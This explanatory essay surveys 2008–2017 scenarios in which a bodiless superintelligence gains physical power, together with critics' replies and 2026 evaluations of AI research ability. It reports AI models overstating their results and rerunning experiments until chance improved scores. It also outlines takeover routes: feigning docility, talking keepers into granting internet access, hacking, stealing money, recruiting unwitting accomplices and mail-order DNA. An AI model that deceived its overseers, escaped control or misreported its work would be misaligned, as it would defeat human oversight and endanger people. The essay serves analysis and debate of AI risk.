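# Early scenarios of a bodiless AI gaining physical power through money, hacking and hired people

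## The objection that software cannot act, and the texts that answered it

Between about 2008 and 2017, a small group of writers who worried about artificial intelligence (AI) described how a program without a body might gain power over the physical world. They were answering a common objection, that software runs inside a computer and so cannot do anything outside one. In their scenarios, the program earns or steals money, breaks into other computers, persuades or pays people to do things for it, and orders custom DNA by mail to build microscopic machines. The best known of these writers were the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and the physicist Max Tegmark.

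Most of the scenarios concern a superintelligence, a hypothetical mind that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field of thought. To affect the physical world, such a mind would need an actuator, meaning anything a system uses to change its surroundings. A robot arm is an actuator, and so is a person who follows the system's instructions. Much of the dispute comes from people forgetting that a person can be an actuator.

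### The objection and its three claims

Alexander stated the objection fairly in question 3 of his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). A superintelligent AI might be far smarter than Einstein, but it is still "just one program, sitting in a supercomputer somewhere". If a hostile government used it to invent weapons, the problem would be the government. An AI acting on its own would have no obvious way to begin taking over the world. The objection is stronger if one adds that people own the computer, pay for its electricity and can switch it off. The program also produces only symbols, and somebody has to act on them before they have any physical effect.

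The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted by Econlib, argued that AI is no scarier than the people behind it, because its creators design it to serve their interests, much as people have done with domestic animals. An essay from the venture capital firm a16z similarly describes AI as a computer program that people own and control like any other technology.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a fuller version of the objection at Vox in August 2014, partly in reply to Bostrom. *Robots will not achieve world domination* (Electronic Design, 2014) reports his argument that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair. Robots able to take over that work would be fantastically complex and would need more robots to service them, which would need servicing in turn. Living things avoid this problem because they grow from cells, which are fairly simple and copy themselves, and robots have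 no such building block. Lee also thought that relationships matter more than intelligence for gaining power, and that any plausible plan for taking over the world would need the cooperation of thousands of people.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had objected six years earlier in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He thought it very possible that a smarter-than-human AI would emerge by 2045, but denied that thinking alone would get it far. Experiments on living cells take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. To be useful, he wrote, AIs "have to be embodied in the world", and the world would often set their pace.

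These arguments conflate three claims that need different answers: that an AI has no way to act on the physical world, that it could not get one, and that people would stop it in time.

The claim that an AI has no actuator was a reasonable description of most AI systems when the scenarios appeared. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, noted that AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. The claim no longer holds, because by late 2026 AI agents (models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account) routinely send messages, run code and buy things. An agent that orders a parcel has changed the physical world, even though a courier carries the box. The claim still has some force when it is limited to robots. The newsletter Understanding AI published a version of this narrower claim, that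 few if any robots have the dexterity to repair overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables. A reader replied that many people already act in the real world on falsehoods spread by others, so humans may not be a safe "air gap" between software and everything else.

That reply belongs to the claim about obtaining actuators, where the disagreement is sharper. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom accepted that an AI would at some point need an actuator to remake the external world, but thought one pair of human hands would probably be enough. They would belong to an accomplice, someone the AI has paid, persuaded, deceived or threatened into carrying out physical steps. Lee estimated thousands of people, and the figures differ because the two writers expected the helpers to do different things. Lee pictured a conspiracy that runs on human labour throughout. Bostrom's accomplice only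 has to help with the preparations, after which the AI builds its own physical manipulators. In his main example it uses molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical form of manufacture by machines that place molecules precisely and can build more such machines. If that technology proves impossible, or needs the years of experiment that Kelly expected, an AI would go on depending on people to run power stations and repair equipment, and Lee's figure looks much closer to the truth.

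Other critics have argued that people would stop a dangerous AI in time. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Don't worry about superintelligence* (2016), granted that the threat is above zero but held that it is rational to proceed as if people will solve the problem of controlling such a system. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, 2017), Michael Shermer cited Yudkowsky's work and answered that there is time to build fail-safe systems.

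The time available depends on how quickly an AI could improve. Bostrom's takeover scenario starts from a seed AI, a hypothetical early AI able to improve its own design. Human programmers do most of the work until the seed AI becomes better than they are at designing AI. From then on, each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the result an "intelligence explosion". A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or weeks.

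Alexander used arithmetic to show how this could happen. Suppose that an AI makes a breakthrough in AI design after nine days, and that each breakthrough cuts the wait for the next by about 10 percent. The waits of 9 days, 8.1 days, 7.3 days and so on add up to a finite total, 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 days, so an AI that starts on 1 January is making a breakthrough every second by the end of March. This assumes that every breakthrough brings the same proportional gain and is no harder to find than the last. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, collected reasons to doubt this. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is only a name for having many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it. Alexander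 himself called rapid self-improvement one possibility among several. In his example of a slow takeoff, fifty years pass between AI of average human ability and AI at Einstein's level, which would give people ample time to test the systems and build institutions around them.

Cautious researchers might also isolate a superintelligence from the beginning. Alexander imagined one in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. He thought this arrangement was possibly safe but certainly useless, since people would build such a system to get things like a cure for cancer. If the experts ask for a cure and factories then produce the chemical that the AI specifies, the AI has gained a way to affect the physical world. This is a good argument against perfect isolation, but it doesn't rule out partial measures, such as testing the chemical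 before anybody takes it.

### The texts in order

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a draft chapter dated August 2006, he wrote that he knew of no major works on global catastrophic risks from AI that he could cite (Yudkowsky, 2006). The finished chapter appeared in an academic collection, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). The cosmologist Martin Rees recommends the book to scientists, policy-makers and ethicists in his foreword.

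Yudkowsky answered a version of the objection that concerns speed, which holds that however fast a mind thinks, it can affect the world only as fast as human hands carry out its orders. He called this a failure of imagination. Molecules interact far faster than hands move, he argued, and a fast mind with slow hands would put all its creativity into finding the shortest path to faster ones. He sketched one such path, which uses mail-order DNA. The draft also answers the broader claim that intelligence is no match for guns or money. Yudkowsky argued that people who say this are comparing a clever professor with a rich executive, when they should be comparing humans with other animals. Mice have neither guns nor money, while humans, who began with no great advantage in claws or teeth, invented weapons and used them to beat lions and wolves. This is a strong argument that intelligence can eventually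 produce physical power. However, humans had bodies throughout and took many thousands of years, so the comparison does little to show that a program could do the same quickly from inside a computer.

Yudkowsky published the short story *That Alien Message* on 22 May 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in reasoning. In the story, humans live in a simulation run by beings who think much more slowly than they do, and it ends with the humans acting on the world outside. Yudkowsky said he was challenging the assumption that a mind can learn only modest amounts from limited data.

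Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the scenarios their most systematic form in *Superintelligence*. The book includes a table of six "superpowers", or strategically useful skills, and describes a takeover in four phases. Bostrom said in the preface that he wrote it for an earlier version of himself, but he expected non-technical readers to be able to follow it. According to Brundage, the subject had until then appeared mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. Bostrom's book brought it endorsements from Bill Gates and Elon Musk.

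Alexander answered the objection directly in his essay "No Physical Substrate, No Problem" (2015), arguing that something able only to communicate could still persuade or hire people to act for it. He wrote it for his blog, Slate Star Codex, whose readers were already arguing about AI. In another post that year, he said he was more than 95 percent confident that an AI far above human level, if one came to exist, would eventually overpower humanity so thoroughly that human survival would depend on the AI's goals. He reported that none of his commenters seriously challenged this, and that many doubted only whether worrying so early was useful. His 2016 FAQ, loosely adapted from Bostrom's book, was for people without that background. In it, he answered the objection by pointing out that a superintelligence, unlike a lone human among lions, would have all of human civilization and technology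 within reach.

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote *Life 3.0* (2017) for the general public. The book opens with a fictional story about a team inside a company that uses its AI to earn money online and then to gain political influence across the world. People remain in charge of the AI in that story, unlike in the takeovers that Yudkowsky and Bostrom described.

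The objection persisted after all of these replies. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a later essay on the same danger, still treats how AIs could be dangerous without bodies as a common question.

### Stories as illustrations

Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not present their scenarios as forecasts. Bostrom warned readers against fixating on the concrete details, which he called "unknowable and intended for illustration only". He reasoned that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could, so a concrete scenario can at best set a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently such an AI might reach its goals. He also wrote in his book's preface that many of its points were probably wrong. Yudkowsky said his DNA route was strictly something he had thought of himself, and that a mind with far more time to think might find another.

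Yudkowsky introduced his scenario with a warning about the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a story more probable when it contains more detail. Every added detail can only lower the probability that the whole story is true. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

The writers wanted to defend the broader claim that some route exists. Yudkowsky compared the task to breaking into a computer by combining several weak vulnerabilities, where an intruder who finds one path blocked tries the next. If three routes were independent and each had a 33 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be about 70 percent. The routes in these scenarios are far from independent, because nearly all of them need human help and most need the AI to stay unnoticed while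 it prepares. A single mistaken assumption could therefore make many of them fail at once.

Readers close to MIRI disagreed about the purpose of the stories. In a forum thread titled *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, one commenter argued that rough examples help casual readers, who might otherwise struggle to picture an abstract step in MIRI's arguments. The same commenter conceded that MIRI might want a plausible story to convince people, without intending to predict anything.

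Treating the stories as illustrations makes them hard to refute. Bostrom stipulated that his AI does not adopt any plan so stupid that present-day humans can foresee its failure, so a critic who finds a fatal flaw in one step learns only that the AI would have done something else. The stipulation also weakens the stories as evidence. A scenario sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve only if its plan would work, which depends on ordinary facts about banks, computer networks, laboratories and people.

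## From intelligence to power in Bostrom's list of six superpowers

Banks, computer networks and laboratories would be useful to an AI only if it had the skills to exploit them. In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked which skills those would be. He supposed that a program wanted to control the world and asked whether it could, leaving its motives for the next chapter. Like Yudkowsky, he traced humanity's dominance over other animals to its greater intelligence, which in his account allowed knowledge to build up over generations. Anything much more intelligent than humans could build up knowledge faster and plan better.

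### Why Bostrom listed tasks

Bostrom thought it misleading to imagine a superintelligent machine as a clever but socially awkward person, as people tend to do. In his view, a mature AI need not lack social skills, and the differences between people are too small to serve as a yardstick. He suggested that the gap between a superintelligence and a person might be more like the gap between a person and a beetle.

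IQ scores are little help in judging a superintelligence's abilities. They are useful for people because psychologists know, for example, that someone with an IQ of 130 is more likely than someone with an IQ of 90 to do well at school and in demanding jobs. Nobody has comparable data about machines. If an AI scored 6,455, Bostrom wrote, we would have no idea what it could do. It might have only a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for solving test questions, and less general intelligence than an ordinary adult. The AI researcher Shane Legg had proposed a broader measure, which adds up an agent's expected performance across a vast range of environments, weighting each by its complexity. Bostrom thought that such measures might help AI developers, but that we still could not tell from a superhuman score what a system could achieve in practice.

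He therefore listed six tasks that would matter to an AI seeking power, and said a system has a superpower if it is good enough at one of them. The last column of the table below gives the standard of comparison, which he explained only at the end of the chapter.

| Superpower | Skills | Strategic use | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving thinking, better ways for groups to form beliefs | Raising the system's own intelligence | The rest of civilization combined |
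| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities, analysing how to reach a distant goal | Reaching distant goals, overcoming intelligent opponents | Strategic rivals |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people and groups, rhetoric, persuasion | Recruiting human support, talking its keepers into releasing it, swaying states and organizations | The people it tries to influence |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Taking computing power, escaping confinement, stealing money, hijacking infrastructure and military robots | Computer security experts |
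| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies, and planning how to develop them | Military force, surveillance, automated space colonization | The rest of civilization combined |
| Economic productivity | Any skills that make intellectual work pay | Earning money to buy influence, services and hardware | The rest of civilization combined |

The list does not include physical strength or dexterity. A person could do nearly all of the listed work at a keyboard, so an AI could excel at it without a body.

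### How one skill could supply the others

Bostrom suspected that building a machine with any one superpower would be "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building one with human-level general intelligence. He allowed for exceptions, such as a specialized engineering AI that might simulate molecules and design microscopic machines but be useless at everything else. But he doubted that such a narrow system could have the full technology research superpower, because engineering also requires understanding what a customer is asking for, foreseeing how a design will behave in use, coping with malfunctions and obtaining materials.

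An AI that began with one skill could use it to gain others. Bostrom called the abilities a system already had its direct reach, and those it could use them to acquire its indirect reach. An AI that was good enough at AI programming could write itself new modules for empathy or political judgement. One that was good at strategy but poor at programming could get human researchers to work on making it more intelligent. He therefore thought that an early AI's social clumsiness would not indicate what it could do later.

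Indirect reach sets no time limit. By Bostrom's account, present-day humanity has the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, provided that people can eventually build one. He thought that a united and patient humanity could go on from its present abilities to colonize much of the reachable universe, and that one could even argue the same of people with stone axes 20,000 years ago. So if persuasion or weapons design is within an AI's indirect reach, the AI could develop that ability given enough time and no interference. This doesn't settle whether it would do so before anybody noticed. In an endnote, Bostrom accepted that where technology research requires physical experiments that design and modelling cannot replace, a superintelligence's advantage would depend on its access to laboratories. Kelly had made much the same objection in 2008.

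### The four phases of the takeover

In Bostrom's scenario, programmers do most of the work on the seed AI during the pre-criticality phase. Once the AI overtakes them, the recursive self-improvement phase begins. The AI develops the intelligence amplification superpower, uses it to acquire the other five, and is superintelligent by the end of the phase. Everything it has done so far has taken place inside computers.

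Next, in the covert preparation phase, the AI works out a long-term plan. It may hide how capable it has become, pretending to be cooperative and docile so that its programmers do not raise the alarm. If they have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades them to connect it to the internet or escapes through a security flaw. It can then spread to other machines and earn or steal money to buy computing power and data.

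Bostrom named three ways the AI could leave the "virtual realm" during this third phase. It could hack into robots and automated laboratories and control them directly, persuade people to act as its arms and legs, or acquire money online and buy services and influence. Hired people might well carry out the purchased services too, but they would need only an ordinary commercial reason to help and might never learn who the customer was.

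In the overt implementation phase, the AI is strong enough to stop hiding. Bostrom described a possible "strike" in which it kills everyone with a weapon it has developed and secretly spread around the world. It might instead hijack political processes, manipulate financial markets or take over existing weapons, though he thought these methods could be needlessly slow. An AI certain that nobody could stop it might not attack people at all. It could cover the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing facilities, perhaps within weeks, and people would die because they had nowhere left to live.

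Most of the argument depends on the second phase, because the AI acquires all six superpowers before it needs a human helper. A reader who has accepted that much has little reason to doubt that it could find one. Yet in Bostrom's main example, which uses mail-order DNA, only the scientific steps need superhuman ability. Bostrom noted that finding a gullible internet user and persuading that person to follow simple instructions takes no more than human intelligence, and people do it every day. An AI far short of superintelligence might therefore reach the three exits, but without the technology research superpower it could not then build a weapon or an industrial base of its own.

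### A definition that rules out equals

At most one agent at a time can have the superpower of intelligence amplification, and the same is true of technology research and economic productivity. According to the last column of the table, an AI has one of these superpowers only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. Suppose that two AIs have abilities *a* and *b*, and that everyone else together has ability *r*. For both to have the same superpower, the first would need *a* > *b* + *r* and the second would need *b* > *a* + *r*. Adding the two conditions gives 0 > 2*r*, which is impossible.

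Bostrom drew this conclusion for all six superpowers, but it is less well supported for strategizing, social manipulation and hacking. Two AIs could, for example, both be far better at hacking than every human security expert. In an endnote on such cases, he allowed that two AIs might share a superpower in an extended sense if neither is compared with the other.

The definition of a superpower already contains much of the chapter's conclusion. If one system is better at developing technology than the rest of the world put together, it takes little further argument to show that it could build weapons nobody could match. The definition depends more on dominance than on ability. Ten equal AIs, each a thousand times as productive as present-day humanity, would not have an economic superpower among them, because each would be up against the other nine. The claim that needs evidence is that one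 system would pull so far ahead while everyone else stayed behind. Bostrom based this claim on the speed of the takeoff. He thought that in a fast or medium takeoff, one project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.

The standard is also very high. Bostrom wrote that a specialized AI earning several billion dollars a year would not have the economic superpower, because it would still be about four orders of magnitude short of the rest of the world economy. Yet that income would pay for a great deal of computing power and human labour, and would be more than enough to use the third exit.

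Readers of the book argued about such a system in *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion thread from an online reading group. One participant worried about an AI that could only trade shares but did it so well that it gathered trillions of dollars, which its owners could spend on research into more general AI. Another replied that people would close the stock markets and make buyers sign paperwork in person rather than tolerate such dominance. A third was more worried about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate, because it would be able to deal with the physical world.

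The reply about closing the markets is persuasive if the AI has to own a large part of the world economy, since wealth on that scale would be hard to hide, but less so if it needs a few million dollars for a particular purpose. A merely very good system could therefore hire people and buy equipment, but it would remain one powerful actor among many, and governments and companies could respond to whatever it did openly.

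### Davis's elephant and MIRI's reply

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, challenged the step from intelligence to power in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had attributed humanity's enormous gain in physical power to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis answered that a much larger increase before humans evolved had produced no such gain. Bostrom's argument treated the gap between a superintelligence and a person as roughly like the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have vastly larger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

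This objection conflicts with Davis's earlier statement in the same review that nobody knows how brain size relates to intelligence across animal species, because there is no useful measure of animal intelligence. If that is right, the elephant's large brain cannot show that great intelligence may bring little power. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* also complained that he had confused intelligence with brain size.

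The evolutionary evidence for Bostrom's side is also thin, since it comes from one species. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* thread asked why Bostrom credited general intelligence, when the decisive change might have been a better ability to store and pass on information. Another argued that people 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with modern technology. A third objected that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Intelligence may explain that spread, and accumulated culture may explain the later technology. But this distinction would offer little reassurance, because an AI that has learned from human writing begins with much of that culture.

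MIRI, where Yudkowsky worked, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It argued that Davis had attacked a stronger view than any Bostrom had claimed. Bostrom's argument did not require every gain in intelligence to bring an equal gain in power, and an AI could have the kind of advantage over people that people have over chimpanzees without being all-powerful. MIRI preferred the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which avoids the word "intelligence". In that version, if people can build systems that program better than people do, those systems can build even better programming systems, and other reasoning abilities may improve along with programming.

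MIRI then listed what it considered the real questions. Will the first superintelligence come from a system that improves itself? How much of the improvement will come from a skill, such as programming, that helps the system improve itself further? Will the gains accelerate or keep stalling? Will they spread to skills such as strategy and persuasion? How fast will all this happen?

These are better questions than whether intelligence brings power in general, but MIRI's reply did not settle them. It offered little evidence on whether skill at programming would carry over to strategy and persuasion. An AI might become superb at writing software but remain mediocre at judging what a bank manager will believe. It would then have a source of power, but a much narrower one than Bostrom's scenario requires.

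The two sides also disagreed about speed. Davis wrote that running a machine faster only saves time, since a slower machine can do the same work if its owner is willing to wait. MIRI replied that saving time is what makes a fast AI dangerous. At a million times human speed, a machine would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. MIRI is right that an opponent with centuries to think would have a huge advantage. But the figure of a million comes from comparing the physical limits of electronics and neurons, so it describes what may be possible rather than what any known system can do. In a footnote, MIRI conceded that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it might matter more than the speed of thought, which would make the AI's progress easier to monitor and regulate.

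### Cegłowski's cats, emus and castaways

In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk given in Zagreb in October 2016, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski gave examples of intelligence not being enough to get one's way. He said Stephen Hawking could study feline behaviour for his whole career and still not talk an unwilling cat into a carrier. He argued that an AI on a server would be in a similar position, because it would have to talk to people to achieve its goals. Einstein, who was strong and could move about, would have to use force on the cat, which might still put up a good fight.

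The cat is a poor stand-in for a person because it doesn't understand language or want money, and it can't be fooled by a forged email. The example also leaves out Hawking's easiest option, asking somebody else to pick up the cat, which is how Bostrom's AI would get its physical work done. Cegłowski's better point was that a very different mind might be no better at thinking like a human than people are at thinking like cats. That objection would apply less to an AI that had learned from human writing than to one that had learned little about people.

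His next example was the Australian campaign against emus in the 1930s. Soldiers with machine guns mounted on trucks failed to destroy the birds, which scattered and disappeared into the landscape. Here the less intelligent side did win. The case shows that a cleverer side with too few people can fail at a task that requires thousands of separate physical acts over a large area. It supports Lee's view that an AI would need many helpers for as long as it relied on human labour. It is weaker evidence about who holds power overall, since the soldiers could go home and the emus were no threat to human control of Australia.

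Cegłowski also described a brilliant roommate who spent his time smoking and playing *World of Warcraft*. The example is about what an AI would want, which Bostrom had deliberately separated from what it could do. A lazy superintelligence might be harmless, but it would still be capable.

Cegłowski's most serious example is the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, in which a brilliant professor and his fellow castaways cannot build a boat. He added that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making microchips again. In his view, intelligence belongs to a whole civilization and can do little when cut off from one. Alexander's FAQ partly answers this, since an AI on the internet would have access to human civilization. But an AI that depended on human factories and power stations could not destroy their operators without harming itself, unless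 it could already replace them. Cegłowski's example therefore doesn't rule out the three exits, but it casts doubt on a quick strike afterwards.

### AI research and forecasting in 2026

Cegłowski argued in 2016 that there was no obvious way to keep improving real AI systems except by retraining them on more data. AI models now help with that retraining. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that models could now automate a major component of AI research and development, since researchers increasingly used them to write code, write tests and check the results. He cited estimates by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of the length of task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in 2026.

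Bostrom's intelligence amplification superpower would also require a system to invent new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this ability in two models for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips, without internet access, to invent a technique for improving an AI model after its initial training. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

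Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look stronger and more original than they were. A researcher would have had to check everything they reported.

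The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did better, but they appeared to know the human method from their training data, and even so neither fully reproduced its results. Owen and Bye inferred that models were still limited by their ability to carry out ideas, as well as to have them. They tested only one invention, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI research as a whole. However, two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also suggest that agents cannot yet do more open-ended research, though they can now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. More recently, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

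In Bostrom's terms, this evidence fits a late stage of the pre-criticality phase. AI does a substantial share of the work of improving AI, but people still choose the problems and catch the mistakes. The models are far from outperforming the rest of civilization at AI research, though they don't need to be that good to speed it up.

AI has come closer to the best human level in forecasting, one of the skills Bostrom listed under strategizing. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time, so the result is effectively a tie. The bots had trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.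 Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

Bots also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times). No AI had won the contest before. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with one of the competing AI companies, cautioned in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that such tournaments are closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. He thought the bots' main advantage was speed, since an AI model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. He expected working out how to use accurate forecasts might be harder than producing them.

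That difficulty matters for strategizing, because these contests cover events that the forecaster does not influence, while an AI planning a takeover would have to predict how people would react to its own moves, including people trying to stop it. It would also need to do this better than its rivals, who can use AI forecasters too.

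## Learning from little data and thinking fast in "That Alien Message"

In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, clever people receive very little data and have a very long time to think about it. A model in a forecasting tournament, by contrast, can use whatever evidence it finds online.

### A message in flickering stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is as talented as Einstein. One day the stars begin to change, one per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The timing is regular only as seen from Earth. Astronomers record the sequence as a string of bits. After 16,384 bits the pattern roughly repeats, which suggests the rows of a grid. The changes stop after about a month and a half. By then the stars have transmitted 256 rows of 512 cells, with 32 bits in each cell, for a total of 4,194,304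 bits, or about half a megabyte.

After studying the grid for ten years, scientists are left with two theories. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. A theory can fit data its inventors have already seen and still be worthless, so researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

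A second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits discredit the leading automaton theories, and physicists start working out how objects move in the five-dimensional space. The third grid, ten years later, contains the first information about acceleration, so they have to revise their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. After seven grids, humanity has received about 3.7 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photograph, and has a good but incomplete theory of another universe's physics.

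Thousands of years later, people can see that some of the objects are tentacles making signs. The senders are trying to teach them the word "rock". Humanity concludes that its universe is a simulation running on one of the senders' computers and that the senders are rather dim, so it pretends to be stupid too. Most people wait in frozen storage while a crew of nine geniuses runs the Earth. Once the senders explain how to reply, humanity persuades them to grant internet access and breaks into their computers. It then solves their version of the protein folding problem, which is to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. It sends hidden messages to laboratories and uses stolen money to pay an unsuspecting sender to mix vials that arrive by post. The contents assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build better machines.

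By this point the reader can see that humanity represents an AI and the senders represent its human programmers. The stars are the AI's only sensor, the lesson about rocks is an early attempt to train it, and the helper is its accomplice. The ending follows the mail-order DNA route that Yudkowsky had sketched in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The hardware that melts whenever people in the story try to build a powerful AI has no such counterpart. Yudkowsky explained that he included this detail only to keep flesh-and-blood humans in the plot.

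The reversal makes it easy to imagine being on the faster and cleverer side. It also gives the AI many abilities from the start, because a whole civilization plays the part, with its mathematics, cryptography and tradition of testing theories. Yudkowsky also chose to make the physicists' best guess correct.

### Half a billion years in three days

In the story, half a billion years pass for humanity while three days pass for the senders. Humanity therefore thinks about 60 billion times faster than the senders ((5 × 10⁸ × 365) / 3 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰). The table uses that ratio to convert the other durations.

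| Event in the story | Counterpart for an AI | Time for humanity | Time for the senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stars transmit one grid | A camera delivers one frame of video | 49 days | 0.00007 seconds |
| Scientists study the grid | The AI thinks between two frames | 10 years | 0.005 seconds |
| Humanity waits to learn how to reply | The AI waits for a way to send messages | 1 million years | 9 minutes |
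| Humanity studies the senders and talks them into granting internet access | The AI persuades its programmers to connect it | 3.5 million years | 30 minutes |
| Humanity works out how the senders' network operates | The AI prepares to break into other computers | 580,000 years | 5 minutes |
| Humanity solves protein folding | The AI does the science behind its machines | 100 years | 0.05 seconds |
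| The whole story | From first data to physical power | 500 million years | 3 days |

In his chapter, published the same year, Yudkowsky defended a much smaller, millionfold speed-up, which MIRI later used in its reply to Davis. At that speed, an AI would have less than an hour and a half to think between two frames instead of ten years, and about 8,000 years in three days instead of half a billion. The story therefore depends on a speed-up 60,000 times greater.

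The table also shows that humanity spends only about 45 minutes of the three days thinking and talking, counting the wait for a way to reply, the persuasion and the network research. Yudkowsky does not say what fills the other 71 hours, but it is probably the laboratory work, the post and the mixing of the vials. If so, physical steps take up about 99 percent of the time, and thinking a thousand times faster would have saved the humans almost no time.

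### How much one bit can reveal

Yudkowsky was answering the objection that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agreed that there is a limit, because one more bit of data cannot, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining probability.

To see why, suppose that every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and that those predicting a 1 have a combined probability of *p*. The bit is then a 1 with probability *p*, in which case the observer can discard the other hypotheses, whose combined probability is 1 − *p*. If the bit is a 0, the observer can discard the hypotheses that predicted a 1, whose combined probability is *p*. The expected probability discarded is *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of one half when *p* is one half.

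Twenty perfectly informative bits could therefore single out one theory from about a million equally likely ones, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A single grid has more than four million bits, so the limit is far above anything scientists achieve in practice. But the same formula shows why most data fall far short of it. When an observer is already 99 percent sure what the next bit will be, the expected loss is only 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2 percent. Yudkowsky also accepted this, noting that a repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version and that a bit carries no information about a quantity uncorrelated with it.

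His standard for perfect learning was Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal named after the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. It treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. This makes it an exact version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so it has 1,024 times the weight of one ten bits longer. As data arrive, the method discards every program whose output does not match them and bases its predictions on the rest.

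No computer can carry out this method in full. Some programs run forever without producing the next bit, and no general procedure can identify all of them. A time limit for each program would avoid that problem, but there would still be far too many programs to try. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of just 300 bits, more than the atoms in the observable universe. A real machine has to guess which few hypotheses are worth testing, and Solomonoff's ideal doesn't show how good those guesses can be.

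Having enough information is also different from being able to use it. The product of two large primes determines both of them, but finding them can take enormous amounts of computing. Yudkowsky showed that there is a lot of room above human performance, but we can't tell from his argument how much of that room a machine could reach. He himself said he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to using its sensory data efficiently.

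### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's best-known example was less cautious. He wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. Three frames are the minimum for seeing acceleration, because two positions give only a speed. The AI might rank Newton's older theory higher, he wrote, but it would be actively considering Einstein's. He added that it might guess general relativity from the first frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass.

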